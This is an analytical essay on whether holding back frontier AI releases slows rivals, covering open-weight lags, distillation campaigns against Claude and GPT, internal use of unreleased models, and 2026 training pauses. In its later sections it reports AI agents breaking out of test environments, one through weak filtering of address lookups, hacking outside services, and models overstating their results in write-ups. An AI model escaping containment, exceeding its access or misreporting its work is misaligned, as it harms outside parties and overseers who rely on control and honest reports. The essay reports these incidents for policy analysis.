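The best open-weight models now mostly come from China, but that was not always so, which may help explain why the seven-month figure is longer than the three-month lag for open-weight models over much the same period. Meta, an American company, published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and Raschka puts it only 71 days behind the closed frontier. In the 17-benchmark comparison, counting only Chinese open-weight models gives a notably longer lag before that month but makes little difference from then on.

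The most recent lags are shorter. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier at release, well below the previous minimum of four months, although Raschka's index and matching rule differ from Epoch's. The model also put Moonshot ahead of the best American open-weight developer. Amazon's Ergo model was 175 days behind the closed frontier when Amazon published it on 1 December.

The Chinese lag may not stay this short. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that having about nine times as much computing power matters more for the US than its current research lead of a few months. Parrack expects extra computing power to speed up research more as AI does more of the work. The lag could then grow even if American developers released everything on time.

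### The limit on a single hold

If the next developer willing to release makes progress independently of the one holding back, its measured lag can be used without adjustment to estimate the public delay, which is the shorter of the hold and the lag.

If that rival learns partly from the leader, but only from released models, it needs about as long to reach the withheld model's level as it would to catch a leader that had halted. In the constant-speed version of Gan's model, this takes 1.3 times the lag if 40 percent of the rival's progress comes from the leader, and twice the lag if 80 percent does. These multiples assume the withheld model is only slightly better than the leader's last release. If the improvement is larger, the rival would need longer.

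| Next developer to release | Longest delay if it works independently | Longest delay if 80% of its progress comes from the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest American rival | 2 to 6 weeks | 4 to 12 weeks |
| Next American rival, if the nearest also holds | 8 to 11 weeks | 16 to 22 weeks |
| Best open-weight developer, by public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | 8 to 12 months |
| Best open-weight developer, by private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 16 to 20 months |

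For American rivals, which have similar amounts of computing power, the independent column is probably more accurate. A six-month hold by one leading American company would then keep a typical new level of capability from the public for two to six weeks, after which customers could buy the same level from a competitor.

The lower rows apply only if all the leading American developers hold back together. The delay then depends on how fast Chinese companies and American open-weight developers such as Amazon catch up, and it could last from several months to well over a year. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear which benchmarks to believe and how much these companies learn from the leaders.

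These figures are for typical models, but a developer is most likely to withhold an unusual one. By 16 October 2026, 176 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5, no open-weight model had matched its cyber score. AISI cautions that its own figure, a lag of four to seven months, does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview made in April. A hold on such a model could last longer before rivals made it pointless, at least for the capability that prompted the hold.

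### What release dates leave out

These studies rely almost entirely on models that developers have made available. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI makes a similar point about closed developers that keep back their best work. If both companies wait before releasing, then

measured lag = true lag − leader's wait + follower's wait.

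When the leader holds back a release, followers therefore look closer behind without having improved. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for six weeks, until 13 October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would have trailed it by 22 days instead of 64, assuming no other proprietary model had reached that score first.

When the follower delays its public release, the gap looks longer instead. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September, 13 days before the public release. Counted from the partner release, Gemini 4 Argon was about four weeks behind Fable 5.1 instead of six.

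Comparisons of release dates leave out private models, which is a serious problem when working out who leads at the technical frontier. For example, they don't count the weeks Anthropic spent working with Mythos Preview internally.

If a rival usually releases an equivalent model six weeks after the leader, the leader can add at most about six weeks to the public's wait by holding its model back longer than usual. This limit applies however long both companies had been using their models in private, provided the rival doesn't depend on the leader's release.

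Release dates also don't show how a rival caught up. A follower might have found the same methods through its own research or copied them, for instance by distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Companies with so much less computing power would probably struggle to stay within a few months of the frontier without learning a good deal from the leaders, but they could also be more efficient or good at choosing which experiments to run.

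Leading developers think their progress speeds up others. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". This doesn't establish how much of the acceleration comes from releasing models, rather than from building them and letting rivals know they can be built.

A rival measured at six months behind the leader could be working independently or relying on the leader. Both kinds of rival can have the same release dates as long as the leader keeps releasing on schedule. The difference would show only once the leader stopped or held back releases.

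## What rivals take from a released model

Chinese developers have learned a good deal from American models through distillation. Chinese researchers describe the practice in their own papers, and American companies have published evidence of it from their logs. These sources leave little doubt that distillation is common, but they don't establish how far behind the Chinese developers would be without it.

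### How distillation works

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, describes a typical project. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

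Larger projects follow the same steps. The developer writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher), and collects the answers. It filters out bad answers, for example by running code to see if it works. Then it trains its own model (the student) to predict the remaining answers piece by piece. The student has normally been pretrained, so it can already read and write before the developer adds these skills.

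Distillation originally meant training the student to match the exact probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that outsiders can't do this with a commercial model because the companies don't give out those probabilities. The companies also hide most of the reasoning their models write before answering, which distillers try to recover. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to an answer it had already given.

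How much of a skill a distilled model keeps depends on its size and on the test. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller Qwen models distilled from it. The tests include two sets of competition math problems, MATH and the harder AIME, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Parameters in use at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
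| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model reaches 86 percent of the teacher's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME, so testing it on MATH alone would make the copy look nearly complete.

Skill at long tasks is harder to copy. Leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train it, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) points out that a model trained to imitate another performs much worse as tasks get longer. The imitating model mostly sees successful examples, so it has few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Lambert adds that in reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and answers from another model can't replace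 them.

Distillers can still use a teacher model to support reinforcement learning. Some of the prompts Anthropic caught were meant to produce tens of thousands of practice tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, and those grades supply the reward.

The White House said in April 2026 that distilled models fall short of the originals. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. He still thinks it unlikely that Chinese developers will pass the American frontier this way, and Epoch AI also sees distillation mainly as a way to catch up. If they are right, blocking distillation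 would lengthen the lag between followers and the frontier but have little effect on the frontier itself.

### The record of extraction

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Chinese firms of distilling its models on a large scale.

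In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies in a joint advisory. The right-hand column below is based on The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's February count | What the US agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
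| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement learning data |
| Alibaba | not covered | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
| StepFun | not covered | Extraction of reasoning and coding skills, late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Z.ai | not covered | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

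DeepSeek, the best known of the three companies Anthropic accused, made less than 1 percent of the exchanges, and Lambert expects they had a negligible effect on its models. MiniMax and Moonshot took much more. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (fragments of words) per exchange, Lambert estimates that the two companies obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. The comparable training stage for Olmo 3 used 20 billion, and Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion are enough to distil R1, so the two companies probably had enough data. Getting good results from the data is harder, and researchers have often found that training on a particular model's answers unexpectedly makes the student model worse.

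Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is the clearest sign in any of these accounts that a new release gives rivals something they can't get from older models. If Anthropic had withheld the new model, MiniMax couldn't have collected from it but could have kept collecting from the older ones.

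Old models are good enough for some purposes. Reuters describes a February 2026 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released almost two years earlier, to generate plans for coordinating AI agents. Holding back OpenAI's newest model would not have affected this project.

Companies can also make distillation harder without withholding anything. Anthropic looks for coordinated accounts and for prompts designed to draw out hidden reasoning. The US agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. Lambert doubts that any company can stop distillation completely while it sells access to its best model.

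Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. In the advisory, the agencies call it "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build their models. They add that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data it obtained this way. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

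Both sides have a stake in the argument. American officials want to show that their restrictions on chip sales still work. Anthropic supports those restrictions and says that people who didn't know about the distillation would take Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions had failed. People close to Chinese developers have an obvious reason to credit the developers' own work. Logs can't settle the argument because they show only what the distillers asked for, not what their models gained from the answers.

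### How much time it saves

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, noted in May 2026 that there was no good quantitative analysis of how much distillation helps, and this still appears to be true in December. Lambert and Epoch AI's JS Denain discussed distillation's role in the US-China gap in September (Lambert 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*).

The nearest thing to a measurement is an April 2026 essay by Epoch AI, which estimates savings in computing power instead of months. It puts together three pieces of evidence:

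- Distilling R1 into the Qwen models gave the students GPQA scores that would otherwise have taken several times more pretraining. On MATH, the saving was a factor of a hundred or more.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks using six times fewer tokens. Its developers made other improvements too, so six is an upper limit for the part due to distillation.
- OpenAI's "mini" models may be several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

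Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power a developer needs severalfold, but not enough to make up for the leading American companies' roughly tenfold advantage.

In Gan's formal model, a lab's stock of chips doubles every six months. If a follower saves two-thirds of its computing power by distilling, it would need three times as many chips without distillation, and getting them at that rate would take roughly nine and a half months. A twofold saving corresponds to about six months, and a fivefold saving to about 14.

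The effect of a hold should be well below those figures. They describe a follower that can't distill from any model, while a hold only keeps it from distilling from the newest one. Better methods also reduce the number of chips a follower needs, so it wouldn't have to wait for as many. The savings apply only to training a model to a given level, which is just part of what a developer uses its chips for.

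scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, tries to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration in Chinese progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025. That is shortly after the US agencies say Moonshot's campaign began, but well after DeepSeek's. The essay itself doesn't consider the method very good. It lists other possible causes, including that catching up is easier than leading, that developers may have trained specifically for the tests in the index, and that the analysis looked at the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

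A convincing study would train the same model three times with the same computing power, once with answers from the leader's newest model, once with answers only from the leader's previous model, and once with no answers from the leader. The second run would match a rival's situation when the leader holds back a release.

### Proof, methods and tools

A release also shows competitors that something can be done, which Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months. Epoch AI's estimates imply that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

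Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview but published a long system card for it, which gave competitors this kind of proof. To keep the proof from them, Anthropic would have had to say nothing about the model.

Published details also help rivals, who don't need many of them. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

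GPT-3 shows how much this route used to matter. OpenAI described the model in a detailed paper in May 2020 but didn't publish its parameters. Ben Cottier's 2022 study of how GPT-3-like models spread found that computing power was the main obstacle for other groups, followed by engineering expertise. Meta gave researchers a model of the same size, OPT-175B, two years after the GPT-3 paper.

In 2020, a follower had a description of the leader's model but had to find the chips. Leading companies now publish much less about their methods, so followers often lack that description, but they can buy access to models whose answers make good training data. This gives them some of the benefit of the leader's chips. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power for companies that have money but can't get enough chips. These companies may also be short of data. *Why Do (Some) Chinese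 AI Labs Distill?* (Xu, 2026), written after visits to most of the leading Chinese labs, rejects the common belief that China has a data advantage.

A rival that knows how the leader built a model still has a lot of work to do. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new model's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run. MiniMax and Z.ai also still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so learning from the leaders hasn't replaced most of their own experimentation.

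Rivals can also use a released model as a research assistant. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that companies could reduce this help by blocking requests related to frontier AI research, which Anthropic has started trying to do. A rival loses less from not having the best model if it has a good alternative. According to scaling01, Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 on one test of writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run efficiently. For that job, at least, Moonshot already had a model as good as the best public American one.

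### Are withheld models harder to catch?

Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in August 2026 that holding back releases was making it harder for open-weight models to catch up, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布”*. Patel said that releases were slowing for political reasons while the companies kept using their newest models internally to improve the next ones, so the gap between internal and public models was growing.

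The mechanism is plausible, given how quickly MiniMax switched to a new Claude, but release dates suggest otherwise. Two days after that summary appeared, SemiAnalysis published the analysis by Cloutier and colleagues, which Patel co-wrote. It divides recent history into three eras and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each. In the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, they took 8.5 months. In the current era of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues find that the time has roughly halved with each era.

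When leading labs hold back finished models, release dates make their rivals look closer than they are, and scaling01 thinks this happened in July, when Kimi K3 seemed to have almost caught up. In the essay, scaling01 reasons that OpenAI and Anthropic had presumably finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1 by then, and that nobody would have talked about catching up if those models had been released.

Cloutier and colleagues reply that waiting before release is not new. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished Mythos Preview in mid-February, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5, a model of the same class. If leaders now wait less, open-weight models should look further behind than before, but they look closer. That suggests followers have become faster, although two models are not much evidence of how long leaders usually wait.

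It would be fairer to measure the lag from when a withheld model became known. scaling01 puts Mythos Preview at about 161 on the ECI and forecast in the summer that Moonshot would reach that level 8.6 months after Anthropic's April announcement, and Z.ai 8.8 months after it. Kimi K3 was only 4.4 to 5.3 months behind released models on the same index. The longer forecast lag seems to support Patel, but Mythos Preview was also an unusually large improvement, and large improvements can take longer to match even when the model is available to everyone, as with GPT-5.5's cyber score.

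Moonshot may have beaten the forecast. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, matched Fable 5.1 on the index used by Raschka, and Fable 5.1 has an ECI of 166. If K3.1 Pro also matches it on the ECI, Moonshot passed Mythos Preview's level within seven months. It may not, because Moonshot's models do better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on the ECI. In July, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on that company's main index. Moonshot could also have learned from Fable 5 for almost five months before releasing K3.1 Pro. Patel could therefore be right about a longer hold, but the measured lags don't yet support the claim.

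Rivals can also get around a hold, because the developer may give selected partners access and some of that access can leak. Anthropic lists security research programmes among the routes that distillers most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts, and security researchers are an obvious group to trust with a restricted model. Thirteen million exchanges would be hard to hide among a few partners, but the 5,000 answers that the Shanghai project needed would be easier to hide.

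Theft doesn't depend on a release either. Axios notes that US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Rivals also do their own research. Based on published work, Lambert thinks Chinese developers have excellent systems for reinforcement learning, the part of training that distillation helps with least.

Once one follower catches up, others may learn from its model. Thinking Machines, an American company, used answers from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, Thinking Machines may have gained some of Claude's abilities without ever using Claude. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American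 developers also build products on Chinese open models. Holding back a model can keep its answers from all of these companies at first, but once one of them reaches the same level and publishes its own model, the others can use that one instead.

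## What continues inside a company while a model is withheld

A company that withholds a model can keep using it while rivals can't. Anthropic started using a first version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, and the public still had no access four months later. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, describes heavy use of the model inside the company for coding and generating data. Both can contribute to the next model, since researchers need code to run experiments and can train new models on generated data.

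In a risk report published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5, previously the company's top model, "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work, in which a model carries out many steps on its own. Anthropic was not broadly slowing its development.

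Model 2 may never have been a candidate for release. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions of its models that it doesn't intend to sell. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, suggests that Model 2 may instead have been withheld because it is specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or too useful to competitors. Only the last two would count as release restraint in the usual sense. The reason makes no difference to the pace of research, because in every case only Anthropic's researchers had the model.

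Anthropic delayed internal use of Model 2 somewhat by reviewing the model before deploying it internally and trying it first in the parts of the company with better controls. The review was much shorter than the one for the risk report and consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible.

By November the unreleased models were apparently much stronger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released and were struggling to make them safe enough for the public. The sources are anonymous, and some of them want companies to stop training new models, which gives them a reason to stress how powerful these models are. But some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician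 used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Most estimates of the internal-public gap measure how long a finished model waited for release. Others compare the internal and public models' capabilities and convert the difference into months of ordinary progress.

| Period | Unreleased model | Gap | How the estimate works |
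|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | GPT-4 | 7 months | From the end of training to release |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 to 9 months | From Amodei's rough date for the training to release |
| February to June 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3.5 months | From first internal use to the release of Fable 5, a model of the same class |
| July 2026 | Model 2 | about 1 month | Difference in index scores, divided by the usual rate of progress |
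| November 2026 | Unnamed models at Anthropic and OpenAI | no figure | Accounts by staff and others |

The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is wide because Amodei wrote in early 2025 only that Anthropic had trained it nine to twelve months before, and he didn't specify whether he meant the version released in June 2024 or the one released that October. The figure for Mythos Preview depends on what counts as its release. *Beware delaying public deployment* gives four months "and counting" because it treats Mythos as still unreleased after Fable 5 came out.

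These waits haven't clearly grown longer, but AI now advances further during each month of waiting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, finds that the length of task AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. GPT-4's seven-month wait covered one doubling at the older rate, and Mythos Preview's wait of three and a half months covered almost one at the newer rate. If progress speeds up further, the gap in capability between withheld and released models would grow even if companies kept to the same release schedule.

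Mythos Preview was also an unusually large improvement. thezvi reports that it scored several months above the trend on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. So when Anthropic's staff began using it, they were ahead of the public by more months of ordinary progress than the length of the wait suggests.

Model 2 is the only one of these models with a published estimate of its capability gap. It was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. thezvi suspects the estimate is too low, because Anthropic may not have bothered to give an internal tool all the general skills that the index measures. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, since its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

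CoBench, a test closer to the company's own work, shows a larger difference. It consists of problems that came up inside Anthropic and that its staff have since solved, and it measures how often a model finds the root cause. Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent and Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a score of 85 percent would indicate a model able to replace its research staff, so Model 2 closed a little over a third of the gap between Mythos 5 and that level. But the test is probably noisy. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, higher than Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve.

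The November accounts describe a lead over public models, but that lead can't be converted into months. Public models were strong at the time, as Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record on the ECI earlier that month.

### Whether internal models speed up research

A lead of a few months matters more if the better model also speeds up its developer's research. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production software. In its August report, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Its safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning that AI might start to accelerate its own development.

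Anthropic argued in its February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk from automating research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concludes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report didn't adequately support this claim. METR considers Anthropic's survey of its own staff weak evidence, and points out that AI could greatly speed up research before it can replace researchers entirely.

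Faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up AI progress. Anthropic's models have improved at a fairly steady rate on the company's index, apart from a jump with Mythos, which the company doesn't attribute to help from AI. thezvi finds this steady rate hard to reconcile with how much the models now do, and suggests that AI progress may be getting harder at about the same time as the tools improve.

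The task lengths in Anthropic's essay are also weaker evidence of acceleration than they look. Claude Opus 3 could handle tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours a year after that. Task length therefore doubled every 2.7 months in the first year but only every four months in the second, when Claude's developers had better AI tools. Three models are too few to establish a trend, however.

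Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. In October 2026, Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

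Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International describes as DeepMind's chief, gave a different impression in an interview that the outlet covered in November. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI has taken over a lot of work that would otherwise have needed more staff. DeepMind's October report is still the better evidence because it includes measurements.

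In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?", from October 2026, Epoch AI tested a harder part of research, coming up with new methods. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method. The public could use these models, so withheld ones may be more inventive.

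Suppose a withheld model makes its developer's research *s* times as fast as it would be with the best public model. Having that model to itself for *h* months then gives the developer

*h* × (*s* − 1)

extra months of research, compared with using public models. For a wait of three and a half months, like Mythos Preview's, a 10 percent speed-up is worth about 11 days and a 25 percent speed-up almost four weeks. Doubling the speed would be worth the full three and a half months, but the true figure must be well below that. Anthropic's research was less than twice as fast as it would have been without any AI, and some of that speed-up would have been available from public models.

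The developer's staff would use the model whether or not it was released, so the developer gains these extra weeks either way. Withholding the model denies rivals the same gain, which makes the hold more effective at keeping them behind. The better the model is at research, the more rivals lose. But the technical frontier still advances at least as fast as the developer can advance it.

### When training did stop

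OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, with quite different effects from a release hold.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed code execution again under tighter restrictions, then reviewed its research projects one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

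At that point OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of work involving Astra, the model whose release the company had delayed because of its possible hacking abilities. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work (research on making models behave as intended) to its more secure systems first, so capability research had to wait longer.

During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention stopping pretraining.

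Gan's model of a takeoff gives a rough idea of how much a full stop would delay a lab. A lab that halted all its capability research for two weeks would end the model's 18-month period five to ten days behind, depending on whether it stopped at the beginning or a year in. OpenAI halted only part of its research, so by this estimate it lost less time.

The large run could have caused a longer delay. If OpenAI hadn't started it before training stopped again in September, it couldn't have begun until 1 October, more than six weeks after the August statement. If the company was relying on that run for its next record, the record would have been delayed by at least as long. OpenAI might have made up some of the time by using the smaller runs to improve the plan.

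The new safeguards also use computing power for as long as they run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If it added that much to all capability research, research in Gan's model would slow by only about 9 percent, because its speed depends on the square root of computing power. A lab would then finish the work of the 18-month period about a month late, a longer delay than either of OpenAI's pauses caused. The real slowdown is probably smaller, since OpenAI monitors only some of its research.

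#### September

On 20 September, an AI agent at OpenAI escaped its restrictions while searching for information. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, explains that the agent exploited weak filtering of internet address lookups to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. On 25 September, the company announced that it had stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the second such stop in three months.

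This went further than August, because OpenAI also stopped much of its own use of the models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October. In the meantime, OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to try to break out of its secure environments and fixed the flaws they found, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

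The stop lasted 11 days if it began on the day of the escape, or six if it began with the announcement. KSL dates the escape to 2 September, which would mean a stop of up to four weeks, but this looks like a mistake for 20 September.

Customers noticed nothing, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for developers kept running. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) points out that OpenAI released a new model, which it rated "critical" for cybersecurity, four days after announcing the pause. The public frontier could therefore advance while OpenAI's work on the next model was stopped, the reverse of what happens during a release hold.

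OpenAI decided not to restart the training run in which the agent had escaped, and to begin a new one with more alignment training. The company could keep whatever its researchers had learned, but it had to spend again some time and computing power that had already gone into the old run, a loss that the length of the stop doesn't include.

#### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models because it was following the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Around that time, after discovering that its own models had escaped from outside test environments, Anthropic froze the settings of some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability. The newspaper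 doesn't report the length of the pause, and non-essential training is unlikely to determine the date of the next frontier model.

A larger delay became public on 30 November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment work. No security incident had forced the decision, and Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Meanwhile, the company's other research and development continued.

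The table applies Gan's formula to the three stops with known lengths, as if each company had halted all its capability research.

| Stop | Length | Delay if all capability research had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | 2 weeks | 5 to 10 days |
| OpenAI, September | up to 11 days | 4 to 8 days |
| Anthropic, before pretraining | at least 6 weeks | at least 15 to 30 days |

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, models a six-week pretraining delay at Anthropic during which research continues. Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

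Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate. Six weeks is enough time for Anthropic to lose its lead to a competitor, and Anthropic's next model could be delayed by as long. But later models also depend on better training methods, which Anthropic's researchers could keep looking for during the delay.

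Competitors further limit the effect of one company's pause. Like a hold, a pause can delay the technical frontier by no more than the nearest rival's lag, which has recently been two to six weeks among American companies. These pauses would not delay the frontier at all if another company was already ahead. During OpenAI's August pause, for example, Anthropic was already using Model 2.

#### A wait before internal use

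Anthropic also announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei described the rule as an experiment. It could slow progress at the technical frontier without delaying a release, since it doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the model during those 14 days.

Lifland estimates how much such a rule would delay two milestones if a company followed it throughout the takeoff. The first is an AI as good as the best human researchers, which could fully automate AI research. The second is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

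| Wait before each new model helps with capability research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei recommends making the longer wait a legal requirement. Lifland's figures for it assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which is generous. All the figures are medians with wide ranges. The delay is longer for the second milestone, presumably because each new model helps to build the next, so starting one later also delays those that follow.

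On these estimates, a 14-day wait would delay the technical frontier several times as much as postponing one pretraining run by six weeks. The wait recurs with every new model, and it limits the use of AI in research, which Lifland expects to become the main source of progress. If DeepMind's October report is right and AI has hardly sped up research so far, the wait would slow progress very little today, but more as models took over more of the work.

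### Lifland's case against delaying releases

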